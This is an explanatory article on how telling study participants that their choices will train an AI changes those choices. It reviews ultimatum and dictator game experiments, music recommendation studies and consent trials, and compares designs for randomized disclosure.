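# Randomized disclosure of AI training use: measuring and correcting the effect of awareness

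## What is the problem that randomized disclosure is meant to solve?

In randomized disclosure, researchers randomly assign study participants to receive more or less information about some feature of the study, then compare what the groups do. Here, that feature is training use, meaning the use of participants' recorded choices to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system. People who know about the training use may choose differently from people who do not, and comparing randomly assigned groups can measure the difference.

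A small example already exists. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), 161 students in Frankfurt each divided money with a partner 30 times. In one round, the student could take 640 points and leave the partner 410, or take 560 and leave the partner 790, with 100 points worth one euro. An algorithm then used the student's 30 choices to predict what that student would do in a new round, and the prediction decided how much money both people received. Much the same procedure, with places in a homeless shelter instead of euros, would produce an AI that allocates scarce places on people's behalf.

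Klockmann and colleagues told every student about the algorithm before the first choice, so the data cannot show how the same students would have divided the money if they had not known about it. The algorithm did well on the usual test. After training on 24 of a student's choices, it predicted the other six correctly about 82% of the time. But the student knew about the algorithm when making all 30 choices, so this figure does not measure how well it would predict the choices of someone who did not know.

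The researchers could have said nothing about the training, but this would have harmed the students. Someone who plays what looks like a one-off game, and later learns that their choices now determine payments to strangers, has lost the chance to refuse or take more care. Saying nothing may also be dishonest. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) note in *Opting In?* that privacy rules increasingly require organizations to disclose AI training and obtain explicit consent, yet disclosure may itself change the behavior those organizations record.

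### Learning a preference from a choice

To learn what people want from what they do, a designer assumes some link between the two and runs it backwards. Suppose a person values a division of money at (1 − w) times their own payoff plus w times the partner's, where w is the weight they put on the other person. For the round above:

- the selfish split (640, 410) is worth 640 − 230w
- the generous split (560, 790) is worth 560 + 230w

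The generous split is worth more whenever w exceeds 80/460, or about 0.17, so picking it implies a weight above 0.17 and picking the selfish split implies a weight below that. Thirty rounds with different payoffs narrow the range. People are inconsistent, so the model makes a choice more probable, but not certain, as its value rises above the alternative's. Klockmann and colleagues fitted a model of this kind in addition to their algorithm, which matched patterns and did not estimate weights. The model had one weight for rounds in which the chooser was ahead of the partner and another for rounds in which the chooser was behind. In their baseline group, the weights were roughly 0.40 and 0.08, respectively.

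The calculation assumes that a person's reaction to a prompt depends only on the prompt, and not on the algorithm that learns from the reaction. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) calls this the assumption that the data are exogenous. Developers commonly adopt it because it is convenient, but it fails when people anticipate how the algorithm will respond to them. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Spotify user who skips a song they like because they fear the service will then play too many similar ones. The user skips the song to influence later recommendations, so the skip is a poor guide to their taste.

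The same can happen with money. For someone whose true weight is 0.10, the selfish split is worth 617 points and the generous one 583, a gap of 34. If they would give up more than 34 points to have the AI learn generosity, they pick the generous split, and the estimate of their weight comes out above 0.17, which is too high even though the arithmetic is correct.

### The dictator game and the ultimatum game

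The Frankfurt rounds are a version of the *dictator game*, in which one person decides how to divide a sum and the other has no say. In the classic form the dictator may pick any division, such as keeping 68 cents of $1 and handing over 32. The other player cannot punish or reward the choice, so economists treat the amount given as a fairly direct sign of concern for others.

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a responder a division of $10, say $8 for the proposer and $2 for the responder. If the responder accepts, both receive those amounts; otherwise, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people tend to reject offers below about 30% of the total, according to earlier research described in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023).

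Treiman and colleagues had participants accept or reject offers of $1 to $6 over 24 rounds, and told some of them that their answers would train an AI. Only one round counted for payment, at 5% of its face value, so rejecting a $2 offer cost a participant at most ten cents.

People who wanted to influence the AI would act differently in the two games. In the dictator game, they would give more (or less). In the ultimatum game, they would refuse offers they would otherwise have accepted. A refusal is harder to interpret, because it can express anger at the proposer as well as a view about fairness. Researchers also use both games to study delegation. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) uses them to find out which choices people consider appropriate when a language model acts for someone.

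### Why knowledge of the training might matter

If informed participants turn down more low offers, there are at least three possible reasons, and two of them long predate AI.

People may change their behavior because they feel watched. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect, after a telephone factory near Chicago where, between 1924 and 1933, output rose among workers whom managers supervised closely as part of a research program. The name now covers almost any change in behavior that comes from taking part in a study. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) found 19 studies designed to look for the effect, 12 of which reported at least some statistically significant evidence of it. The studies differed so much that the reviewers thought little could be known securely about the effect's size or mechanism. Cameras may affect behavior less than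 human observers do. *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research* (Herath, Kulas and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies and found that about 15% of participants said a camera had changed what they did. This figure relies on self-reports, and the results varied widely between studies.

Online participants know that researchers record their answers, whether or not they are told about AI training, so the effect of that observation cancels out when the groups are compared. The effect of anything shown only to the informed group remains. In the ultimatum experiments of Treiman and colleagues, only the informed participants saw a picture of a webcam on every round. It was meant to remind them of the training, but it also suggests that someone is watching. The team later ran the experiment without the picture, and people still gave up money to make the AI fairer,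 according to the magazine Government Technology. The picture therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference, although an AI that learns from people's answers is itself a sort of audience.

Participants may also guess what the researcher hopes to find and try to provide it. In 1962, the psychologist Martin Orne introduced the idea of *demand characteristics*, the cues from which participants work out a study's purpose and how they should behave. *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings* recounts that Orne had noticed how helpful participants were and thought that many were playing the "good subject" for the sake of science. A message about training a fair AI could easily be such a cue.

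The most direct recent test in an allocation game found little sign of this. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, gave 751 people a dollar to divide. They told one group that they expected the instructions to make people give more than usual, told another that they expected people to give less, and told a third nothing. The messages changed what people believed about the hypothesis, with 57% of the first group thinking it was that people would send a large share, against 14% of those told nothing. Yet the three groups gave an average of 35, 31 and 32 cents, and the differences were not statistically significant. The data are still compatible with an increase of up to about eight cents in the first group. In earlier work that Woodley and colleagues cite, blunter requests, of the form "you will do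 us a favor if you do X", did change how people acted. So demand probably plays a small part when the wording is neutral, and could play a larger part when it is not.

The remaining reason is the *teaching motive*, the wish to shape what the AI learns. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this with a robot that knows it may walk on pavement but must learn whether it may walk on grass. If grass is also fine, a "literal" person walks on whichever is convenient, while a "pedagogic" person deliberately walks on the grass, because the robot learns something new only from that path. In the paper's model, the pedagogic person adds to the ordinary reward of each step a bonus proportional to how far the step moves the robot's belief toward the truth. The bonus is larger the more the person cares about teaching.

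The person on the grass exaggerates a preference they really have. When fairness is involved, the teaching motive can also lead people to teach the AI a rule they do not follow. For example, a participant who keeps most of the money in private may share more when training an AI because they think machines ought to share. The data need to be interpreted differently in these two cases.

Only the motive to teach the AI is specific to training use. In a study without an AI, participants may still feel watched or try to please the researcher, but they have nothing to teach. It is less certain that this motive drives people in these experiments. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' own university, Wouter Kool points out that the team did not ask participants about their motives, and that they "may not really be thinking about the future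 consequences". In a follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) told some participants that they were training an AI to respond to proposals in a later session. Careful calculation of earnings favored accepting low offers, but the participants rejected them, which the researchers take as a sign of intuition more than deliberation. A teaching motive need not involve much calculation, but the result fits poorly with the idea that participants were patiently teaching the AI.

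### The awareness effect

The *awareness effect* is the difference between what a person chooses knowing of the training use and what the same person would choose without knowing. Statisticians write such a quantity in terms of potential outcomes. Let Y(aware) be the person's aware choice and Y(unaware) their unaware choice. Then

awareness effect = Y(aware) − Y(unaware).

The definition covers every reason for the difference, including discomfort at an onlooker and eagerness to please.

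Suppose that Y is the smallest offer, out of $10, that a responder would accept, and that four invented participants look like this:

| Participant | Y(unaware) | Y(aware) | Awareness effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | $3 | $2 |
| B | $2 | $2 | $0 |
| C | $3 | $4 | $1 |
| D | $4 | $4 | $0 |
| Average | $2.50 | $3.25 | $0.75 |

A researcher can observe only one of A's two numbers in the table on any one occasion, because A either knows about the training or does not. Asking A twice does not solve this. If A is told about the training first, A cannot unlearn it, and any habit it creates may persist after the reason for it is gone. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found that people who had trained an AI kept choosing the same way after hearing that their new answers would not be used for training. If A is told only before the second round,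 the effect of the news is mixed with the effects of practice and boredom, and the change of instructions also draws attention to what the study is about. Comparing people who volunteer for AI training with people who decline does not help either, since the two groups may have differed from the start.

Random assignment can recover the average effect, though not A's own. The average of the individual differences equals the difference between the averages, $3.25 − $2.50, and a researcher can estimate each average from a different group of people, provided that chance alone decides who is in which group. There are six ways to inform two of the four participants. If A and B are informed, they average $2.50 against $3.50 for C and D, so the estimated effect is minus one dollar. If C and D are informed, the estimate is plus $2.50. The other four splits give 50 cents twice and one dollar twice.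 The six estimates average 75 cents, the true average effect.

So the method is right on average, but with only four people it can be badly wrong in a single experiment. Larger groups reduce the error, roughly in proportion to the square root of their size, which is why the first ultimatum experiment of Treiman and colleagues compared 110 informed participants with 103 uninformed ones.

### Full, general and delayed disclosure

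Researchers can assign the message participants receive, but not their awareness. They have to decide what to tell participants who do not get the whole truth beforehand. Three levels of disclosure cover the main possibilities.

| Disclosure | When | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Before choosing | "Your choices will train an AI system called Divider, which will split money between future participants in this study." |
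| General | Before choosing | "We may use your answers in research and in the development of technology." |
| Delayed | After choosing | "The choices you just made will train an AI system that will split money between future participants. If you do not want this, you can withdraw them now." |

*Full disclosure* means telling participants that their choices will train an AI, which AI, and whom it will affect. The Frankfurt instructions came close. They named the type of algorithm, explained that it would learn from the 30 choices, and said whose payments it would decide. Participants had to answer control questions correctly before continuing. The ultimatum experiments disclosed less, because they didn't tell the informed participants how the AI would use their answers. A participant who thinks the AI will copy their refusals has reason to answer differently from one who thinks it will learn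 to make better offers.

*General disclosure* gives participants only a broad, true statement. The music experiment of Cen and colleagues is a model for this. One group heard that the study would test an algorithm that learned their preferences and then recommended songs to them, while the other heard only that the aim was to learn what music the general population likes. Some readers will guess the specifics behind a broad statement. A participant who takes "development of technology" to mean AI is no longer unaware, which makes the measured difference between the groups too small. Cen and colleagues saw a similar risk in their comparison group, whose members might plan ahead for an algorithm because they do so every day on Spotify.

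With *delayed disclosure*, participants choose first, then learn that their data is meant for AI training and are offered the chance to withdraw it. Awareness is less likely to affect their choices than with a broad statement, because they get no hint beforehand. But the people who withdraw may not be typical. If those who object to the training are also those who would have chosen differently had they known, the remaining unaware choices no longer represent the randomly assigned group.

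## Do people choose differently when they know they are training an AI?

People do choose differently in the ultimatum game, at least when little money is at stake. Treiman and colleagues found in 2023 that people who knew their answers would train an AI rejected more low offers than people who did not know, and the team has reported the same pattern in later work. Experiments with other tasks are harder to interpret, mostly because they varied something other than whether people knew about the training.

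### Rejecting more low offers

In their first experiment, Treiman and colleagues analyzed the answers of 213 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All read that they could return for a follow-up session within a few weeks. Of these, 110 also read that their answers would train an AI that they would meet in the follow-up. The other 103 read nothing about training. Everyone then responded to 24 offers, half from a proposer labeled as a person and half from one labeled as an AI. The informed participants saw the words "Offer used to train AI" on each round.

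The researchers counted offers of $1 to $3 as unfair and offers of $4 to $6 as fair. Informed participants rejected more of the unfair offers (p = 0.01, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up in about one in a hundred experiments if the message had no effect). The groups did not differ on fair offers. The gap on unfair offers, estimated from the test statistics, was about 0.36 standard deviations, or roughly a third of the typical spread between participants.

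Rejecting an unfair offer cost little because one round was paid, at 5% of its face value. The most someone could lose by refusing an unfair offer was 15 cents. If each amount came up equally often, someone who refused every unfair offer earned about five cents less on average than someone who accepted everything. Basic pay for the six-minute session was about 85 cents. Treiman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people accepted more unfair offers as the sums grew, and they suggest raising the stakes to see when people stop giving up money to train the AI.

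Participants could also have been rejecting low offers so that they would earn more in the follow-up session, when the bonus rate was due to rise from 5% to 15%. Refusing $2 cost them at most 10 cents, while teaching the AI to offer $4 instead of $2 could later earn them another 30 cents. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with three groups. As in the first experiment, one group (127 people) expected to meet the AI they trained, and another (101 people) was told nothing about training. The third group (107 people) was told that other participants would meet the AI but that they themselves would not.

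Both informed groups rejected more unfair offers than the uninformed group did, by about 0.62 standard deviations for people who expected to meet the AI and 0.69 for people who did not. Hope of a better offer later therefore cannot explain the whole effect. The two informed groups did not differ significantly, but with groups of this size the true difference could be as large as 0.3 standard deviations.

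The results for fair offers were less consistent. Informed participants refused more $4 offers, which the researchers had classed as fair, in the second experiment but not in the first. The gap on unfair offers was also larger in the second experiment, at 0.62 compared with 0.36 for people who had read the same message in the first, though chance could explain that difference.

In 2024, Treiman and colleagues reported five ultimatum game experiments in which participants who knew they were training an AI again rejected unfair offers more often, whether or not they could benefit from the training. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis. All this work comes from Wouter Kool's CDM Lab and its collaborators at the university, so a successful replication elsewhere would be stronger evidence than another one there.

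Training an AI is different from playing against one, and research on AI opponents is mixed. The European's *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI* describes a study in which people were more willing to accept ten cents out of a dollar from an AI than from a person. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* covers five games, including the ultimatum game, and in all five people made choices that lowered payoffs when the other player was an AI. In the 2023 experiments, whether the proposer was a person or an AI made no significant difference, and the researchers suspect this was because participants saw only an anonymous outline of their partner. Informed and uninformed participants faced the same mix of proposers, so reactions to AI opponents cannot account for the gap between the two groups.

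### Does it matter whom the AI will affect?

Participants who trained an AI for strangers rejected about as many unfair offers as those who trained one for themselves. If they wanted to protect the people who would meet the AI, they should have cared who those people were. Treiman and colleagues considered whether people trained a fair AI for others in the hope that others were doing the same for them. That is less likely given a later version of the experiment, in which the researchers told participants that nobody in the study would meet the AI. The results were very similar, according to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work.

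People may have wanted the AI to be fair regardless of who encountered it. Or the message may have changed their choices for reasons that had little to do with the AI's future.

The Frankfurt experiment by Klockmann and colleagues varied the AI's consequences much more thoroughly. All 161 dictators knew about the algorithm, and the researchers randomly assigned them to five groups that differed in whom the algorithm's division would affect and how.

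The table shows how often dictators chose the option that paid them more. The right-hand column covers only the rounds in which one option was better for the dictator and the other was better for the partner.

| What the algorithm's decisions affected | Dictators | Selfish choices, all rounds | Selfish choices, rounds with a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current pair | 34 | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| The current pair and a future pair | 34 | 71.1% | 68.3% |
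| Both pairs, with the current pair also earning half of what the future pair receives | 30 | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, but with a 50% chance that the current players swap these extra earnings | 31 | 58.7% | 48.4% |
| The current pair, with a 50% chance that its members swap what the algorithm gives them | 32 | 63.9% | 58.2% |

Telling dictators only that their choices would affect a future pair made almost no difference. They chose selfishly 70.3% of the time without the future pair and 71.1% with it. Klockmann and colleagues chose their group sizes to detect differences of about seven percentage points, so they would probably have missed an effect of two or three points. The dictators also had limited influence over the future pair, because the algorithm would give equal weight to the choices of that pair's own dictator.

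Linking the two pairs' earnings gave dictators a reason to be more selfish. If the algorithm learned to favor dictators, the current dictator would profit again when the future dictator did. The researchers therefore expected more selfish choices, but the increase was small and not statistically significant.

With linked earnings and no possibility of a swap, dictators took the selfish option in 73% of the rounds with a conflict. That fell to 48% when they might have to swap places with their partner. Some of this drop is self-interest, since a dictator who may receive the partner's share has a reason to make it larger.

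Klockmann and colleagues worked out how large this reason was. Let D be the dictator's payoff from a division and R the partner's. The dictator receives D from one of the 30 rounds and D again from the algorithm's decision for the current pair. The linked earnings add half of either D or R, each with a probability of one half. If the dictator treats all these divisions alike, the expected total is

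2D + ¼(D + R) = 2.25D + 0.25R.

Even someone who cares only about money would therefore give the partner's payoff one tenth of the total weight. This simple self-interest explains an increase of 0.10 in the estimated weight on the partner, but the actual increases were larger. The weight rose from 0.34 to 0.51 in rounds where the dictator was ahead, and from about −0.04 to 0.25 in rounds where the dictator was behind.

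The researchers compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules for a society without knowing their own place in it. They also suggest that anxious participants may have overestimated their chance of losing from the swap. Dictators who faced a swap took 13.9 seconds over each choice, compared with 9.9 seconds for those with linked earnings and no swap, which would fit either explanation.

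Whether the future pair contributed anything is less clear. Dictators were less selfish when a swap affected earnings from a future pair than when it affected only the current pair (48% against 58% in rounds with a conflict), but the evidence for this difference weakened when the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The effect of adding a swap to the linked earnings survived the same correction.

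Klockmann and colleagues conclude that information alone does not make people take responsibility for the future effects of training an AI. The information in their Frankfurt experiment was about a future pair, and it went to people who already knew about the training. With no uninformed group, the experiment measured the effect of different consequences, not awareness. Its conclusion therefore need not contradict the ultimatum experiments, where a message about training was enough to change behavior.

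The two lines of research mostly agree where they overlap. In the ultimatum game, people who already knew about the training behaved much the same whether the AI would affect them or others. In Frankfurt, adding a future pair made no detectable difference. Other features could also have contributed to the contrast, including the game itself and the larger payments in Frankfurt, where participants earned about 13 euros on average. None of these experiments compares informed with uninformed dictators, and Treiman and colleagues say it is unclear whether their result would hold in the dictator game.

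### Does it matter what the AI will learn?

Someone trying to teach an AI needs some idea of how it learns. Treiman and colleagues did not tell participants how the AI would learn from their answers, and they point out that it could have used the same answers to maximize its own earnings, minimize the participant's, or make fair offers. They predict that people would punish low offers more if they thought the AI was maximizing its own earnings than if they thought it was matching their idea of fairness.

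In the three experiments that Treiman and colleagues reported in 2025, the AI would learn to respond to proposals from the participants or from other people. This reverses the financial incentive. A participant who accepts $2 out of $10 earns $2 now and teaches the AI to accept $2, which lets a future proposer keep $8. Participants who expect to be that proposer therefore have an additional financial reason to accept.

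Participants rejected the unfair offers anyway, which counts against the idea that they were training the AI for their own profit. It is weaker evidence that they acted on intuition, because they might also have rejected the offers after deliberately deciding to teach the AI to stand up to unfair proposers.

The clearest evidence that people respond to how an algorithm learns comes from music. Cen and colleagues distinguish between naive and strategic users of a recommendation algorithm. Let z be a recommended item, b what the user does with it, and U(z, b) how much the user gets out of that. A naive user considers only the present item and chooses the b that maximizes U(z, b). A strategic user who expects T recommendations chooses a way of behaving that maximizes the expected total

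U(z₁, b₁) + U(z₂, b₂) + … + U(z_T, b_T),

knowing that today's behavior affects which items come later.

Their example is a cat video that a user would enjoy but that might lead to a stream of more cat videos. Suppose, with invented numbers, that watching it is worth 3 and skipping it is worth 0. If the user watches it, the next two videos will also be about cats and worth 1 each. If the user skips it, the next two will be more varied and worth 3 each. Watching gives a total of 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and skipping gives 0 + 3 + 3 = 6. The naive user watches the video and the strategic user skips it, even though they like it equally.

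With only one recommendation, strategic and naive users behave identically. With more than one, only strategic users' behavior depends on how they think the algorithm works and on how long they expect to use it. Cen and colleagues tested both predictions.

The researchers recruited 750 people to use a music player and analyzed 657 of them, after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme results. At the start, half learned that they would receive personal recommendations, and half learned only that the study was about popular taste. Everyone then listened to songs in a five-minute warm-up. Before a second five-minute session, a third of the participants read that the algorithm would now pay more attention to "likes" and "dislikes", a third read that it would pay more attention to how long they listened, and a third read neither message. This 3-by-2 design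 produced six groups. The player picked songs at random in both sessions, so differences in behavior could not come from what the algorithm recommended.

People who thought "likes" and "dislikes" mattered most to the algorithm used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought listening time mattered most. Cen and colleagues put the ratio at 1.9 in their summary. People without information about the algorithm fell in between.

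The promise of recommendations also led people to give 3.6 more "likes" and "dislikes", skip three more songs within the first five seconds and spend roughly a fifth less time on each song. They seem to have given the algorithm more feedback at the expense of listening to music. The effect on "likes" and "dislikes" was larger among people who used music recommendation services more than once a week, who presumably had more to gain from good suggestions.

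Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that information about how the algorithm learns affected people who expected its recommendations more than people who didn't. They call this result surprising, and it fits the strategic model less well, because under that model the information should matter most to people who will receive recommendations. People who expected none may have wanted to help the researchers learn about popular taste, or they may have brought habits from Spotify. They may also have taken a message about "likes" as a hint to use the button.

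Cen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that participants were mainly doing what they thought the researchers wanted:

- Each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, and it gave no details of how the algorithm worked. Even so, the promise of recommendations affected every type of behavior the researchers measured.
- Some changes involved behavior that the instructions had not mentioned. People who read about listening time, for example, used fewer "likes" and "dislikes".
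- Younger and older people responded in different ways. The promise of recommendations led to 5.6 more quick skips among people under 35, but only 1.3 more among older people.

These arguments make simple obedience unlikely, but they do not rule out every effect of the researchers' wording. Even without seeing the other description, someone who reads that a study will test a music discovery algorithm may decide that a helpful participant gives plenty of feedback. A message about listening time could also draw attention away from the "like" button. People of different ages may also have different ideas about how to be helpful.

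The participants' own accounts are more persuasive. When the researchers asked whether they ever tried to "talk" to an algorithm or hide things from it, about 47% clearly described doing so on the platforms they normally use. This figure is rough, because ChatGPT sorted the answers and its totals varied considerably over ten attempts. But some answers leave little doubt about the motive. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up during the study because they loved the band and wanted to hear similar music.

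The music experiment shows what happens when people expect to benefit personally and when they have different beliefs about the algorithm. It does not measure the effect of knowing about training in general, because both halves of the sample knew that the researchers would learn from their behavior. The model of strategic users is too narrow for the ultimatum game. It counts only the user's own future rewards, so it predicts no change among people who will never encounter the AI. To explain why those people rejected more unfair offers, the model would need to include concern for others or for fairness itself.

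### What happens after the training ends?

In a 2024 study by Treiman and colleagues, people who had trained an AI continued to reject unfair offers more often in a second session, although they knew that their new answers would not train one. This suggests that teaching the AI was not their only reason for choosing differently.

The researchers concluded that the new behavior had become habitual. In WashU's article, Kool says the behavior continued "even when it was not called for anymore," which is what one would expect from a habit. But psychologists have struggled to produce strong habits in people in the laboratory, even after a lot of practice. The 2023 version of the game had only 24 rounds and took about six minutes, which is not much time to form a habit.

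People may instead have changed their minds about what they should accept. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning of others' preferences* provides evidence that this can happen. Participants responded to ultimatum offers before and after learning another person's preferences about unequal divisions. They could acquire an aversion to inequality this way and apply it to offers from new proposers. Training an AI does not involve copying someone else, but a person who spends 24 rounds considering which offers an AI should learn from might also form a firmer view of what is fair.

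Participants may also simply have remembered their earlier answers and wanted to be consistent, or they may not have believed that the training was over. Returning for the second session was voluntary, so if the message about training affected who came back, the returning groups would be less comparable than the original ones.

A desire to teach the AI could explain why people began to reject more unfair offers in the first session. That motive alone doesn't easily explain why they continued in the second, unless they thought the AI was still learning. Habit could explain why the change persisted, but not why it began.

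### Why do people change their choices?

The music experiment gives good evidence that people want to influence algorithms. Participants adapted to what they thought the algorithm noticed, and some explained why. Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016, is an example from outside the laboratory. It learned from conversations on Twitter, and Treiman and colleagues recount that users deliberately taught it to produce racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Tay's users were not a random sample, but the episode shows that people who want to teach an AI will not always teach it to be fair.

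The case for a teaching motive is weaker in the ultimatum game. People rejected unfair offers at similar rates whether the AI would affect them, other participants or nobody in the study, and they kept doing so after the training ended. They also rejected unfair offers when the AI was learning to be a responder, although accepting would have paid better. Someone who believes that an AI should be fair might do all of this, except perhaps continue after the training ended, but this explanation is hard to test because it predicts the same behavior in so many situations.

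The message may instead bring fairness to mind more readily. Most people already dislike a $2 offer out of $10, and a reminder that someone or something will learn from their answer may lead them to act on that dislike instead of taking the money. Kool similarly suggests in WashU's article that the experiment may have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. This would explain why it mattered so little whom the AI would affect.

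It is not obvious why the reminder, "Offer used to train AI", would make people think more about fairness. It does not mention fairness, and the game already presents them with one lopsided offer after another. Perhaps the thought of setting an example makes them ask which answer is right. If so, the salience and teaching explanations are closely related. The difference is whether people care about the effect on the AI or are only prompted to think about their own standards.

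Participants may also want to look good or to please the researchers. The test by Woodley and colleagues suggests that stating the researchers' expectations has little effect on giving in the dictator game. But people can change their behavior when they expect someone to examine it, even if the examination doesn't affect their pay. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants earned money for correct answers and could change an answer after seeing an AI's recommendation. When the recommendation differed from their first answer, the control group followed it 79% of the time. People who expected a member of the research team to review their use of AI followed it about seven percentage points less often. They also got fewer answers right and so earned less, apparently because they wanted to avoid looking dependent on the AI.

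A participant who rejects $2 to avoid looking like a pushover would be making a similar sacrifice. The comparison is imperfect because the message in the ultimatum game was about an AI, not a researcher reviewing the answers. Wanting to look good might also explain some of the persistence, since the same research team would see whether people were consistent in the second session.

People can react to an algorithm even when they are not training it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) used Newcomb's problem, in which a person takes either a closed box alone or the box and a smaller prize. In the standard version, the box contains a large prize only if a predictor expected the person to leave the smaller one. In one of the studies, 201 people made this choice five times and learned after each round what an AI had predicted. The AI always predicted that some people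 would take both and that others would take only the box. The two groups' choices diverged over the rounds, and the AI influenced people even after its predictions had failed repeatedly.

When the AI always predicted that people would take both, its accuracy rose because more of them did so. The AI had not improved.

In the ultimatum game, the evidence favors the view that the message brings out people's existing concern for fairness, much more than it makes them calculate what the AI will later do. Wanting to look good and wanting to teach the AI may both add to this, but the comparisons so far cannot separate the two. In the music experiment, by contrast, people adjusted their behavior to the details of the algorithm to get something from it. An awareness effect measured in one of these settings is therefore a poor guide to its size in the other, or to how much more people would give in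 a dictator game.

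## How can a study vary what people are told about AI training?

Researchers can vary what participants know about training use in four main ways. The design affects both the measurement and which choices are available for training the AI.

| Design | What participants learn before choosing | Whose choices train the AI | Tried with AI training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel disclosure | Everything, something broad, or nothing until afterward | Everyone's, apart from withdrawals | In part |
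| Randomized use | The truth about their own choices, which for some people involves no AI | People selected by chance | Yes |
| Randomized probability | A stated chance that the AI will learn from their choices | A random share of each group | Apparently not |
| Disclosure between blocks | Nothing before the first block and, for some people, everything before the second | Everyone's, or only those of informed people | In part |

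### Medical trials that randomized information

Medical researchers have faced a similar problem, because what a doctor tells a patient about a treatment can change how well it works. In *Does informed consent influence therapeutic outcome?* (1986), Dahan, Caulin and colleagues gave hospital patients with insomnia a placebo. Doctors first asked a randomly chosen group for informed consent, and the placebo worked better for the patients they had not asked.

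*A randomised clinical trial of the effect of informed consent* (Bergmann and colleagues, 1994) found the opposite result in patients with cancer pain. The researchers gave patients one dose of the painkiller naproxen and one of a placebo, in random order. They told 25 of the 49 patients nothing about the trial and the other 24 everything. Six of the informed patients refused to take part, and the rest reported more relief than the uninformed patients from both the drug and the placebo (p = 0.012).

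The drug's advantage over the placebo was somewhat larger among the uninformed patients, though this could have been chance (p = 0.08). If the difference was real, informing patients changed the drug's measured advantage. Awareness may also affect more than the average response. In the first ultimatum experiment by Treiman and colleagues, informed participants' answers depended more strongly on the size of the offer.

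The six refusals weaken the comparison because only informed patients had the chance to refuse. The 18 who stayed in the informed group may have been unusually hopeful or trusting, and might have reported more relief whatever they were told. The same bias could arise in a study of AI training if one group learns more than another before agreeing to take part.

In a later trial, *Nocebo effects by providing informed consent in shared decision making?*, Holzhüter and Hamann (2020) gave 51 psychiatric inpatients either a thorough or a simple explanation before a placebo sleeping pill, and found no clear effect. The patients already knew that the pill was a placebo, so a longer explanation may have had little to change. All three trials were small, and they are more useful as models for a study's design than as evidence of the direction in which information will change people's responses.

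### Different messages about the same use of data

In the parallel design, the researchers plan to train the AI on everyone's choices and randomly vary only whether each person receives full, general or delayed disclosure. They can then estimate the effect of awareness by comparing full with delayed disclosure, and the effect of the broad statement alone by comparing general with delayed disclosure.

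In the closest experiment so far, *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) randomly assigned 1,039 employed Americans to watch one of two short videos. Both showed AI systems doing tasks such as drafting presentations and communicating with customers, but only one explained that companies can train these systems on data from monitoring their employees. The groups therefore differed in what they knew, but not in how employers could use their data.

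People who saw the fuller video said they would be less willing to document their work. Among participants who had useful work information in places such as personal email or their AI chat history, the fuller video made people about 6% less willing to share any of it with their employer. These are survey answers, and nobody checked what participants later did at work. The fuller video also tied AI training to surveillance, which many people dislike anyway, so it may have alarmed them as well as informed them.

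The control video is worth copying because, without it, the groups would also have differed in whether they had just been thinking about AI and their jobs.

Vague wording can change behavior, so a general disclosure may not work as a neutral control message, even though it is true and need not mention AI. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) offered 610 people a choice between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and a personalized one worth 35, which required sharing data with an AI. In two versions of the experiment, the data might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would raise a later price by 30 coins. In a neutral version, people who shared data faced the same possible loss from a random surcharge.

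Some participants read that the chance of the loss was 30%, and about half of them chose the personalized basket whether they risked a leak or a surcharge. Others read only that the chance was between 10% and 50%. Of these, 56% chose the personalized basket when they risked a surcharge, but only 42% did when a leak would expose their preferences, and 34% when it would expose their gender, age and income range. They had no financial reason for this caution, because even with a 50% chance of a leak, the personalized basket was worth 35 − 0.5 × 30 = 20 coins on average, the same as the standard one.

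General disclosure likewise leaves open how likely the use is and what it involves. Some readers may become guarded, and their choices would then be a poor substitute for those of unaware people. The comparison is limited, because Erlei and colleagues saw the effect in whether people shared data. When the same people then bargained with the pricing algorithm in a version of the ultimatum game, the threat of a leak made little difference to which offers they refused. Even so, a study with general disclosure as its only baseline could not show whether the vague wording had affected people.

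Saying nothing does not guarantee a neutral baseline either. In the music experiment, people who read nothing about how the algorithm learned used more "likes" and "dislikes" than people who read that listening time mattered. Cen and colleagues infer that the people told nothing already assumed, from services such as Spotify, that the buttons count. Participants on research websites may likewise assume that someone will train an AI on their answers. Delayed disclosure therefore measures how people choose under their everyday assumptions, which may include some suspicion of training.

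### A complete protocol for parallel disclosure

Suppose researchers want to train an AI to divide money, using 20 dictator game choices from each participant. The steps below come from several fields, and no published study of AI training appears to have used the whole sequence.

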